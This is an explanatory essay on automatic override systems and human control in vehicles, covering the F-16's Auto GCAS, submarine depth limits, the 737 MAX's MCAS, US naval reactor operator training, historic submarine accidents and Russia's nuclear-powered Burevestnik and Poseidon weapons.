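In 2016 a student pilot turned his F-16 at more than 8 g, which drained the blood from his brain and made him lose consciousness. The jet fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor in another aircraft called on him to recover. It then rolled upright, climbed and levelled off with nobody flying it. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, attributes the rescue to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The F-16's limit on pilot inputs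 hadn't protected the student, because the airframe can withstand 8 g better than some pilots can.

Auto GCAS is software that works as follows.

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite-navigation position and its altitude.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, stored on board.
3. If the two meet, it prompts the pilot to pull away, and holds off until the last moment at which a pilot would normally have acted.
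4. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot doesn't have to do anything to start the recovery but can override it, Defence Blog reports.

An automatic recovery can start later than a warning, because a warning must leave the pilot time to notice it and react. A jet diving at 60 degrees at 250 metres a second loses about 217 metres of height every second, and pulling out at 5 g uses up roughly another 750 metres. If rolling upright takes one second, the recovery has to begin about 970 metres above the ground, plus a margin. Allowing the pilot three seconds to respond puts the warning above 1,600 metres, where a pilot attacking a ground target may be diving deliberately. A warning early enough for a slow pilot will therefore annoy a quick one, while an automatic recovery can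 start late enough to avoid interrupting either.

The case for such software is even stronger in an uncrewed aircraft, because the link to the operator can be delayed. If the operator's video is a second old, the jet in this example is already 217 metres lower than it appears on screen. NASA has designed its version to work on uncrewed aircraft and light aeroplanes as well as military jets.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

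The Air Force gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in this order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must automatically manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

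*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, which means that designers accept failing to prevent some crashes when the two requirements conflict. An unwanted 5 g climb could hit another jet in the formation. Even a harmless one would interrupt an attack, and after a few of those, pilots would want to turn the system off. A system that catches 98 percent of dives and stays on saves more people than one that catches every dive but is switched off for most flights. Parasuraman and Riley described this problem as "disuse". The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* calls the do-no-harm requirement "rather obvious" but adds that it can make big differences to a design.

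The pilot's override follows from the same priorities, but it carries a risk. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, fighter pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in hard turns, become disoriented, are overloaded, or fixate on a target. An unconscious pilot can't override the automatic recovery, but a disoriented pilot who is convinced that the jet is already climbing might do so and crash.

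### How many pilots has it saved?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This is the most recent official total, though it is undated. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's Israeli business put the total at "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft" on 2 December 2026, while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Both totals exceed the Air Force's forecast of 10 pilots saved over the F-16's remaining service life.

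These counts cover recoveries after which investigators concluded that the pilot would otherwise have died, which can't be certain in every case. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot in an F-16 without Auto GCAS blacked out and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke up after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely, NOWnews reports. If the jet had carried the system and the ground had been slightly higher, the flight might have been counted as a save. Still, the student in the 2016 case was less than four seconds from impact, and it's unlikely that many of the other pilots were about to wake up.

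The laboratory also estimates that ground collisions of this kind account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 percent of them, so it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The record so far is too short to confirm this. The flight tests, which ended in 2010, are encouraging. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which by the usual statistical rule is good evidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries would fail once started. The tests are weaker evidence of how often the system would start a recovery unnecessarily or fail to start one when needed.

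Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s but came into service late. The Air Force halted the programme based on accident data that left out hours flown, an omission a flight surgeon found when he reviewed the data in 2003. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who had reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure.

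The F-35 got the system in 2019. The US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers have so far had equipment that only warns the pilot and suggests how to avoid a crash. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) points out that this can't help an unconscious pilot. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting the automatic version. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers first had to develop a partly digital computer for them. In January 2026, Taiwan's defence minister promised that installation would start at the end of the year if tests went well.

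He made that promise two days after another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the software takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed.

### How deep, how fast

A submerged submarine weighs as much as the water it displaces, so it has no spare buoyancy to lift it in an emergency. The crew controls its depth with hydroplanes, horizontal fins near the bow and at the stern. If the stern planes jam in the dive position at high speed, the submarine can reach a depth that crushes the hull before the crew stops the descent.

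Flooding is the other danger. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard *Design Policy, Principles, Testing and Acceptance Requirements for Watertight Integrity of Submarines* (2010) gives figures for a nuclear-powered attack submarine at its greatest permitted depth. The largest hole the crew could survive would let in 1,368 cubic metres of water an hour, while a single pump can remove 22. Blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air doesn't help much at first because the water pressure outside is so high. The submarine has to drive itself upward with its propeller until the leak slows and the tanks begin to empty.

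British submarines carry Manoeuvring Limitation Diagrams, which chart the combinations of speed, depth, pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and plane angle from which the crew should be able to recover after a jam or a flood of a specified size. At depth, going fast is dangerous because the planes might jam, but going slowly is also dangerous because a flooding submarine needs speed to climb.

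In *A Study on the Safety Operational Envelope of a Submarine in Jamming* (2017), Park, Kim and Shin used a computer model to calculate safe operating limits for a submarine with jammed stern planes. They simulated a jam at 13 degrees, at speeds from 10 to 100 percent of the design speed, and assumed that the crew needed 5 seconds to notice it and 10 more to start the recovery. In 15 seconds, a submarine moving at 20 knots with its nose 20 degrees down descends about 50 metres.

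When the planes jammed in the dive position, the simulated crew raised the bow planes, stopped the propeller to weaken the jammed planes' effect, and blew the forward ballast tanks to lift the nose. They blew the after tanks and sped up again only once the nose pointed up. In the run at 80 percent of design speed, this happened about 52 seconds after the jam.

At 70 percent of design speed or less, the submarine could recover from a jam that began at its maximum permitted depth before reaching the depth where its hull would collapse, which Park and colleagues assumed was 20 percent deeper. At 80 percent or more, it had to start shallower. A plane can jam at any moment, so the safe course is to stay at depths from which the submarine could recover. The model didn't include flooding, and a slower crew would need tighter limits.

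### Who can break a depth limit?

The British diagrams are advice for peacetime. A captain under torpedo attack may reasonably decide that a jammed plane is the smaller risk, and software that enforced the diagrams would take that choice away.

The U.S. Navy has relied on authorisation to limit how deep its submarines dive. Under its *Operating Depth Policy*, an older manual chapter, engineers at the Naval Sea Systems Command recommend a maximum depth for a submarine leaving the shipyard, and the admiral responsible for the submarine force normally authorises it. On the first dive the keel goes no deeper than 200 feet, in water no deeper than 400. Later dives approach the authorised depth in steps of at most 200 feet, and of at most 100 feet in the lower half of the range. The Navy requires a report whenever a submarine exceeds its authorised depth, so the captain can break the limit but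 has to account for it afterwards.

That is slow compared with Auto GCAS, but the decision about how deep a repaired submarine may go can wait for a signal from headquarters.

### Joysticks and junior sailors

Until the end of the Second World War, very few submarines could exceed ten knots under water. At normal speeds of two to six knots, a diving officer could control the submarine by directing three sailors, one each on the bow planes, stern planes and rudder, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarine Maneuver Control* (1992). Crews of faster submarines have less time to correct a mistake.

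The American Virginia class has "fly-by-wire" steering. A pilot and co-pilot use joysticks, and computers send their commands to the rudder and planes over duplicate data lines, so that one failure doesn't cut the connection. The two do the work of four people, and software handles many functions automatically, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an association for supporters of the US submarine force. The National Interest's *The Navy's Virginia-Class Submarines Now Have a New Mission* describes how the operator can order a depth and speed and leave the small corrections to the software. The Royal Navy's *Dreadnought-class submarines to get 'fly-by-wire' technology* (2021) says Britain's planned Dreadnought class will use similar technology for heading, pitch, depth and buoyancy, in place of the manual control on the Vanguard class.

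According to another article from the Naval Submarine League, most submariners had reservations about the joystick at first. But the change also put senior sailors at the controls on the Virginia. On earlier classes, two of the most junior sailors aboard steered while two senior ones sat behind them and checked.

It isn't public whether the software would block an order that took a submarine outside its safe envelope. The computers also add faults of their own, so for the Astute class the British Ministry of Defence replaced the old diagram with a Safe Manoeuvring Envelope that accounts for the ways the new control system can fail.

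A computer could probably notice a jammed control plane in less than the 5 seconds that Park and colleagues allowed, but letting it blow the ballast tanks by itself would be risky. A false alarm would send the submarine to the surface, perhaps in front of the enemy it was hiding from or under a tanker's hull. If the planes had jammed in the rise position, blowing the tanks would make things worse, so in that case Park and colleagues have the crew reverse the propeller instead. A submarine has no direction that is always safe, unlike an aircraft about to hit the ground, which can nearly always escape upward.

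### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both airliners had a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In both crashes, the reading was wrong.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. Shannon Beers, a US Air Force officer, argues in a 2025 paper that Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost and delay of simulator training and deliberately left MCAS out of the flight manuals. According to the summary in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, when the false readings came, the pilots faced repeated nose-down commands and contradictory warnings that nobody had trained them to handle.

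That explanation fits the first crash better than the second. By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to disconnect it, and the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air stopped them from turning the manual trim wheel, which they needed to bring the nose up. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

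American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also practise for it in a simulator.

Beers concludes that aircraft shouldn't secretly override their pilots, and that designers shouldn't count on perfect human performance in a crisis to make up for faults they could have prevented. The second conclusion is a fair argument for Auto GCAS.

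### When an override helps

An override is worth having if the harm it prevents when the danger is real outweighs the harm it does when the danger is not. Let p be the share of activations in which the danger is real, L the loss avoided in those cases, and F the loss that a false activation causes. Then the override helps if

p × L > (1 − p) × F

If only one activation in ten is warranted, an override still prevents more harm than it causes as long as a false activation does, on average, less than a ninth of the harm that a warranted one prevents. Auto GCAS easily meets this condition, because an unnecessary 5 g climb usually just spoils an attack and gives the pilot a stiff neck. But a false activation of the original MCAS soon after take-off could kill everyone aboard.

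Reliable sensing raises p. Auto GCAS works largely because the ground doesn't move and an air force can map it in advance. It would be harder to trust where an enemy jams or falsifies satellite navigation, because the software might then compare the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain. When two sensors disagree, the software can't always tell which is wrong, so leaving the pilot in charge is often sensible, though not if the pilot is unconscious.

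A narrow trigger makes the machine more likely to be right when it overrules the operator. Auto GCAS acts only when almost no time is left to avoid a crash, so it rarely overrides a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. By contrast, the Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad.

Whether an override is needed depends on how much time is left. A drone boat that will drift to the edge of its permitted area in ten minutes has time to message its operator, but the diving jet loses 217 metres every second.

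The Patriot crews also had very little time, but they had no action they knew to be safe. Climbing away from a hillside is safe whether or not the pilot needed help, whereas the safety of firing an interceptor or holding fire depends on whether the target really is a missile. People often defend automatic firing by pointing to the shortage of time, but that doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the target. Even an automatic reactor shutdown, usually the safe choice for the reactor, can deprive a flooding submarine of the propulsion it needs to climb.

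Operators also need to know that the override exists, what triggers it and how the vehicle will handle once they switch it off. Training is difficult because a good override acts so rarely that most pilots will never encounter it outside a simulator. NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation command, quotes a test director as saying that new terrain-warning software for older Hornets "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct". Pilots who start flying lower because they expect the software to prevent a crash lose some of the safety it adds.

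## Who may operate a naval reactor, and why is direct human control preferred?

To control its reactors, the US Navy relies much more on selecting operators and giving them exact instructions than on automatic limits. An F-16's flight computer, by contrast, applies the same limits to every pilot.

"Restricting hands-on control" of a reactor can mean three things. A navy can limit who may touch the controls, for instance by requiring a year of training. It can limit what qualified people may do, by making them follow a written procedure for every start-up. Or it can replace their work with automatic equipment. The published American record shows strict rules for people and procedures but opposition to replacing operators with automation, so those rules are not evidence in favor of an automated reactor.

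### What Rickover told Congress

*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) gives the clearest public account of the preference for direct human control. Rickover had headed the US naval reactor programme since the late 1940s and was responsible for 153 reactors. He addressed a House subcommittee on 24 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. He said that naval plants had simple systems so that they would need as little automatic control as possible: "Reliance is primarily placed on direct operator control."

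He also said that a naval plant should absorb expected changes in power and temperature without anyone having to act immediately. This makes it easier to leave people in control, because they don't have to react quickly. In a pressurised-water reactor, the type the US Navy uses, this stability comes largely from the water.

1. The captain orders more speed, and a sailor opens the throttle, which sends more steam to the turbines.
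2. The steam generators draw more heat from the water that circulates through the reactor, so this water returns cooler and denser.
3. Denser water slows neutrons more effectively. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so the reactor's power rises.
4. The extra power warms the water again, and the reactor settles at a level that matches the demand for steam.

Physical effects keep the chain reaction balanced from second to second without a person or computer moving a control rod, so reactor operators don't have to adjust it constantly, as a pilot does when steering a first-person-view drone. Operators start the reactor up and shut it down, keep its temperature in the right range, and look for faults and respond to them. Much of this work is at level 1 on the ten-level scale, but the scale covers only people and computers, so it leaves out the physical effects that make the fastest adjustments.

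Naval reactors have little automatic control, but they do have protective equipment that can scram them (shut them down rapidly by inserting the control rods) when a reading passes a limit. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn, a former engineer on the programme's staff, illustrates the safety margin with a training project in which new engineers designed a reactor core. They had to show that it would shut down safely even if one control rod stuck outside the core.

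Rickover based his case for less automation on simplicity. He thought that designers who leave too little margin in the basic plant add complicated equipment to make up for it, which makes the plant less reliable. He also acknowledged to the subcommittee that operators would inevitably make mistakes. But he didn't compare plants with more and less automation, and the automatic controls of 1979 were very different from modern software.

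The programme's newer documents give less detail about automation. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors, still describes its plants as stable enough that operators need not act immediately when conditions change. It also lists automation among the new concepts in the Columbia-class submarine, but doesn't specify whether this includes the reactor. Houston (2026), the programme's current director, told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the programme was testing new instrumentation and control systems. He also said that its workforce keeps a "human-in-the-loop", but he was describing engineers and other staff, not sailors on watch at a reactor. Outsiders can't tell how closely the newest plants follow the 1979 policy.

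### A year of training before the first ship

The director interviews every officer candidate, now hundreds a year. According to Krahn, senior staff first hold three mostly technical interviews. The interviews have no fixed list of questions, so a candidate may have to solve a calculus problem or talk about world affairs.

Senior naval officers often asked Rickover to drop the interviews and accept anyone with good enough grades who passed the course. He replied that the interviews identified people who had good grades but would fail the course, and others who would pass it but could not be put in charge of a reactor. Krahn considers the selection process highly successful, based on its results. Those results can't show how rejected candidates would have performed, so they don't prove that the interviews picked the right people.

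Enlisted sailors, who do much of the hands-on work, don't need a degree. In 1979 they needed a high-school diploma, at least a C in algebra and good scores in two aptitude tests. A serious criminal offence disqualified a candidate, and repeated traffic violations could too. Any sailor who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy permanently lost the right to operate a reactor.

Trainees then spent six months in a classroom and six months at a working reactor on land. Rickover said they had about 700 hours of lessons, then studied some 60 plant systems, each of which took about four hours to learn and be tested on. Officers trained to be the engineering officer of the watch, who runs the plant during a shift. At one site they stood at least 180 hours of training watches, and spent 70 percent of that time in other jobs, including those of the sailors they would supervise. Finally, three examiners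 independently graded an officer's performance during a whole watch, and all three had to pass him.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's training course has hardly changed in length, and each half now lasts 24 weeks. Some trainees learn on retired submarines moored in South Carolina. After the course, officers and sailors must qualify again on every ship they join.

A January 2025 Navy personnel instruction applies these requirements to officer assignments. Officers need a year of formal training and must qualify to stand watch, and Naval Reactors examines those who want to serve as engineer officers. The Navy may assign only officers on an approved list to nuclear duty, so a ship short of engineers can't use a capable officer from another department who isn't on the list. Captains must complete a course at Naval Reactors before they take command, so they also understand the plant.

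The biggest visible change is the use of simulators, which Rickover rejected for training beginners. He said that when a trainee made a mistake on a simulator, the instructor just moved a switch back, so the trainee learned to expect no consequences. The programme now uses simulators of whole engine rooms, but trainees must still qualify on an operating reactor before their first tour at sea. That seems a good compromise, since a simulator can reproduce accidents too dangerous to stage in a real plant.

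Strict entry requirements don't guarantee careful work afterwards. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped chemical checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating in qualification tests at the training site in South Carolina, where a cheating ring had operated for at least seven years. Neither case led to a reactor accident, but both show why a navy has to keep checking its reactor operators after they qualify.

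### What a qualified operator may do

Even qualified operators have little freedom. Rickover required strict compliance with detailed written procedures for normal operation and emergencies. An operator may not, for example, use a quicker way to start a pump just because it worked on the last ship. Engineers who knew the plant's design prepared and approved the procedures, and the programme updated them with lessons from all its reactors.

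Unlike the envelope protection in an F-16, these limits often leave the operator able to do what the procedure forbids. They depend on the operator's discipline and on a supervisor who notices deviations. But a procedure is much easier to change than a computer built into the plant.

Operators can also misidentify a problem and follow the wrong procedure, so the programme teaches them the reason for each step. Before a trainee started a pump, an instructor would ask what the step was for, what would happen if the trainee skipped it, and what else in the plant it would affect.

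The accident at Three Mile Island shows what can happen without that understanding. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators misread their instruments and thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

This is a serious argument against direct human control, because the plant would have been much safer if the operators had left the pumps alone. Rickover declined to judge the accident before he had all the facts, but said the published ones seemed to support his principles. Better-trained operators might well have recognised the leak. A navy can apply both lessons by training operators to understand the cooling system and making the system hard to turn off.

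### The heat that remains after shutdown

The Three Mile Island core melted after the chain reaction had stopped. Reactor fuel contains radioactive fragments of split uranium, which go on breaking down and releasing decay heat. A standard approximation gives this heat as a share of the reactor's earlier power:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose a reactor has run at 100 megawatts for 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. An hour after shutdown (t = 3,600), the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.040. Their difference, multiplied by 0.0622, gives 0.0096, so the reactor still produces about 1 megawatt.

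| Time after shutdown | Decay heat of a 100-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 2.5 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.0 megawatt |
| 1 day | 0.4 megawatts |
| 1 week | 0.2 megawatts |

One megawatt can boil away about 1.6 tonnes of water an hour. A submarine on a slow patrol uses only part of its reactor's power, so the real figures are often lower than those in the table. If the reactor had been running at 20 megawatts, each number would be a fifth as large. Even then, nobody could switch the reactor off and leave it unattended, as they could with a diesel engine.

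In July 1961 a leak cut off cooling to a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19. The reactor had shut down, but its fuel kept getting hotter, and the submarine had no backup cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and built one from pipes and valves aboard. It worked, but eight of them died of radiation exposure within about three weeks.

The K-19 accident shows the value of having people aboard who understand the plant and can repair it. It's much weaker evidence for manual control, because a backup cooling system would have made the repair unnecessary. Decay heat falls slowly and predictably, so automatic equipment can handle it well. Designers can also let water circulate by convection, without a pump or operator. At most, decay heat shows that a reactor needs reliable cooling for a long time after shutdown. Whether a vehicle could provide that cooling with nobody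 aboard is a separate problem.

### A crew beside its only engine

When a civilian power station shuts down, others on the grid can supply its customers. Rickover pointed out that a warship has no grid to take over. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says the crew also depends on the reactor for air, water and heat. American submarines carry batteries and a diesel generator for emergencies, but these can only drive the submarine slowly, and the diesel needs air from the surface.

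An unnecessary scram is much more harmful on a submarine than at a power station. A power company mainly loses money, while a submarine may lose speed when it is flooding or trying to escape a torpedo. The engineering officer and the captain can weigh the danger to the reactor against the danger to the submarine, if time and procedures allow, but an automatic system that monitors only the reactor can't. This is the best reason for keeping people in control, and it's stronger for a submarine with one reactor than for an American aircraft carrier, which has two.

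The crew's closeness to the reactor is a weaker reason for direct human control. People who sleep near a reactor have a strong incentive to run it carefully, and they can reach most of the plant to repair it. But closeness doesn't make a tired operator react faster. Rickover cited the crew's closeness as a reason for strict design standards. For instance, he refused to save weight by removing shielding. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would have made the submarine only 2 percent lighter while increasing the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

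That shielding also weakens the argument for using automation to move operators away from the plant and protect them from dangerous doses of radiation. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports that its operators' average exposure from their work is less than a tenth of what an average American receives from natural and medical sources.

### Secrecy and a single director

Secrecy partly explains why governments restrict who may operate a naval reactor. Much of the training material is classified, and trainees in 1979 had to do their "homework" at the reactor site. A government that wants to protect the design has to vet everyone who learns how it works. But secrecy is no reason to prefer a person to a computer, since software can be classified too. Secrecy also makes the policy harder to evaluate, because researchers can't compare how often different plants shut down unnecessarily or how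 often their operators make mistakes.

Accountability comes closer to explaining the policy. US law makes the Naval Reactors office responsible for the Navy's reactors, from research and design to training, operation and disposal. Rickover had argued that if several admirals each controlled a part of the programme, nobody would be responsible for the whole. He required captains to write to him regularly about problems with their plants, so the office that approved the designs also heard about these problems.

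One director could be just as accountable for an automatic plant. That accountability would be harder to maintain if an outside company wrote the control software and changed it every few months, as may happen with the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, because the director would have to understand each change well enough to answer for it.

Concentrating authority in this way also carries a risk, because a wrong assumption by the director's office can end up in the design, the training and the procedures. Rickover's programme had some protection against this, because the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an advisory committee independently reviewed the safety of its ships.

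The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. By the statistical rule of three, this is good evidence that the accident rate is below about one in 2,500 reactor-years. With the 97 reactors now in operation, a rate at that limit would still mean about one accident every 26 years. The record also doesn't show how much manual control contributed to safety, as opposed to stable designs, selective recruitment and frequent inspections.

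### USS Thresher

The Navy's record covers reactor accidents, but a submarine can be lost without one. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room. In its account, seawater short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down.

The submarine then lacked the power to drive itself upward. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but that failed, probably because moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the system. The hull collapsed about five minutes after Thresher reported "minor difficulties" to its escort ship.

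Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustics analyst, disputed some of this. He argued from underwater sound recordings that an electrical failure stopped the reactor's cooling pumps and that no major flooding occurred before the hull collapsed. He and the court disagreed about what failed first, but both accounts include a loss of reactor power when the submarine badly needed it.

After a scram, standard procedure required Thresher's crew to shut off steam to the turbines so that the reactor plant wouldn't cool too quickly. Restarting the reactor took several minutes. But the plant still held a lot of hot water and steam, and a 100-megawatt reactor would still have been producing about 2.5 megawatts of decay heat after one minute. The crew might have used this energy to drive the submarine upward briefly, at some risk to the plant.

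Nobody knows whether that would have saved Thresher. The Navy changed its procedures afterwards so that crews could restart a reactor faster. It also introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of stricter checks on the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface.

The loss is evidence against automatic shutdowns that ignore the state of the ship, but it doesn't show that direct human control is enough. Trained operators were at the controls, but the procedure left them little room to put the ship's safety ahead of the reactor's. Giving operators more freedom is also risky, because they may damage a reactor in response to a false alarm. The Navy responded with a better procedure, agreed in advance, when it is easier to get right than during an emergency.

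### A Soviet submarine with a crew of about 30

The Soviet Union took the opposite approach with Project 705, which NATO called the Alfa class. It wanted a small, very fast submarine that could chase American ones, and a large crew would have taken up too much space. The designers automated much of the propulsion plant and let the crew run it from a central control room. Most of the crew of about 30 were officers. American attack submarines of the period carried more than 100 people, though they were also larger.

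The submarines reached about 40 knots. They showed that a small crew could operate a highly automated naval reactor with 1970s technology.

They were also difficult to keep in service. The reactor's coolant, a molten mixture of lead and bismuth, solidified at about 125 degrees Celsius, so it had to stay hot even in port. When the heating equipment on shore proved unreliable, the navy kept reactors running at the pier. The navy withdrew the first submarine from service after its coolant solidified. In 1982 coolant leaked from the reactor system of another submarine, which took years to repair. The Soviet Union built only seven of the class and retired most of them by about 1990.

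The coolant caused the worst of these problems, which critics of automation sometimes cite. A crew of 100 would have had the same difficulty with frozen metal. The small crew could, however, carry out fewer repairs at sea, which left more work for people on shore. Project 705 differed from American submarines in its coolant, hull, crew and maintenance, so its history can't establish whether manual or automatic control is safer.

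### Britain and France

The United States first shared its naval reactor technology with another country under a 1958 agreement with Britain, whose first nuclear-powered submarine, HMS Dreadnought, used an American reactor. Unlike the US Navy, the Royal Navy draws its submarine captains from the warfare branch and has specialist marine engineers run the reactor. A British captain therefore depends more on the engineers' judgment than an American captain who has qualified on the plant does.

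Britain also has a Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the crews and the organisations that supply the submarines. In 2009 it warned that British submarine reactors fell well short of good practice because they were vulnerable to a loss of cooling water and because crews might struggle to control the submarine's depth after an emergency shutdown, the problem Thresher had faced 46 years earlier. The government released a censored version of the warning in 2011.

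The French Navy trains its reactor operators at a military school for atomic energy in Cherbourg. Its new Suffren-class attack submarines have a crew of about 65, roughly half that of an American Virginia-class submarine. Naval writers often describe the Suffren as highly automated, but its smaller size and automation outside the reactor plant, in steering, sonar or weapons, could account for much of the difference in crew.

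Neither Britain nor France appears to have published anything like Rickover's statement on how much reactor control it leaves to operators. Both describe their training in general terms, but neither publishes its rules for individual watches. China seems to publish nothing useful on the subject. The preference for direct human control is therefore well documented only for the United States, which is not enough evidence to call it standard practice among navies.

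### What Australians may do

Under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines that carry no nuclear weapons. The United States plans to sell Australia at least three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s. These will be "sovereign Australian warships", according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, and Australian sailors will operate and maintain their reactors.

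The sailors must first complete the American training course and serve aboard US submarines. The first three Australian officers graduated from the US Navy's Nuclear Power School in July 2023. Foreign nationals can therefore be allowed to operate an American naval reactor, but they need an agreement between governments as well as the usual qualifications.

A country may be permitted to operate a naval reactor without getting full access to the technology. Australia, Britain and the United States said in 2023 that Australia would receive its reactors as complete, welded units that need no refuelling during their service lives. Australia also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines. A 2024 law created an Australian naval nuclear safety regulator, so the country's American-trained operators will work under a division of authority closer to Britain's than to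 America's.

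## Can a nuclear-powered vehicle run with nobody aboard?

American naval reactors have trained operators nearby. Without them, a reactor has to be controlled by software or radio command, and spacecraft are the only vehicles known for certain to have run this way for long. In April 1965 the United States launched SNAP-10A, a satellite with a small experimental reactor. Controllers started the reactor from the ground, and it ran for 43 days until an electrical fault shut it down. The Soviet Union put about 30 reactor-powered radar satellites into orbit between 1970 and 1988.

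Russia says it has run reactors with nobody aboard in the air, in the Burevestnik cruise missile, and under water, in the Poseidon vehicle. President Vladimir Putin announced both weapons in 2018.

### Burevestnik: a long flight, partly confirmed

Burevestnik, a Russian missile that NATO calls Skyfall, probably has a jet engine that heats incoming air with a nuclear reactor instead of burning fuel. The hot air pushes the missile forward as it leaves the engine. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* describes the range as nearly unlimited in principle.

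On 26 October 2025, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway* gives the average speed as 933 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for a cruise missile. Russia had closed a large area around Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago about 850 kilometres long. If the missile stayed there, it flew more than 16 times the archipelago's length.

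CSIS reports that the Norwegian government confirmed the launch from Novaya Zemlya, and the Norwegian Intelligence Service's *A global technology and arms race* puts the flight at "several thousand kilometres". The claimed 14,000 kilometres remains unconfirmed, and distance alone can't prove that the reactor powered the flight. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Russian commander's claim that a new air-launched missile burning ordinary fuel has a range of more than 6,500 kilometres.

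The Barents Observer describes Burevestnik's reactor as partly cooled by open air, so a long flight should leave some radioactivity behind. Five days after the test, Norway's nuclear safety authority had measured no abnormal radioactivity. This is weak evidence against the Russian account, because the nearest station on the Norwegian mainland is about 900 kilometres from the launch pad and staff change its filters only once a week.

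Earlier tests went badly. According to American intelligence, Russia lost one missile at sea in 2017. In August 2019 an explosion on a barge in the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists shortly after a crew had lifted a reactor from the seabed. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that two service members also died and that Russia never identified the weapon, which the United States said was Burevestnik.

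In May 2026 Putin said that work on both weapons was "in the final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. The Norwegian service had said earlier that year that Burevestnik still needed years of testing. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, arrived at Novaya Zemlya in August. It isn't clear whether a launch followed.

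### Poseidon: one short run, on Putin's word

Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* cites Russian media reports that Poseidon is about 20 metres long and weighs some 100 tonnes. Arms control experts have estimated its warhead at two megatons. According to The Barents Observer, Putin said that a submarine launched a Poseidon with a booster engine on 28 October 2025, and that its reactor then started for the first time and ran for "a certain period of time", which he did not specify.

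Earlier trials seem to have tested less. Kristensen and colleagues mention an apparently aborted test in November 2022 and a mock-up launch in January 2023. According to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims*, the January trials probably only ejected test rounds, without starting a reactor.

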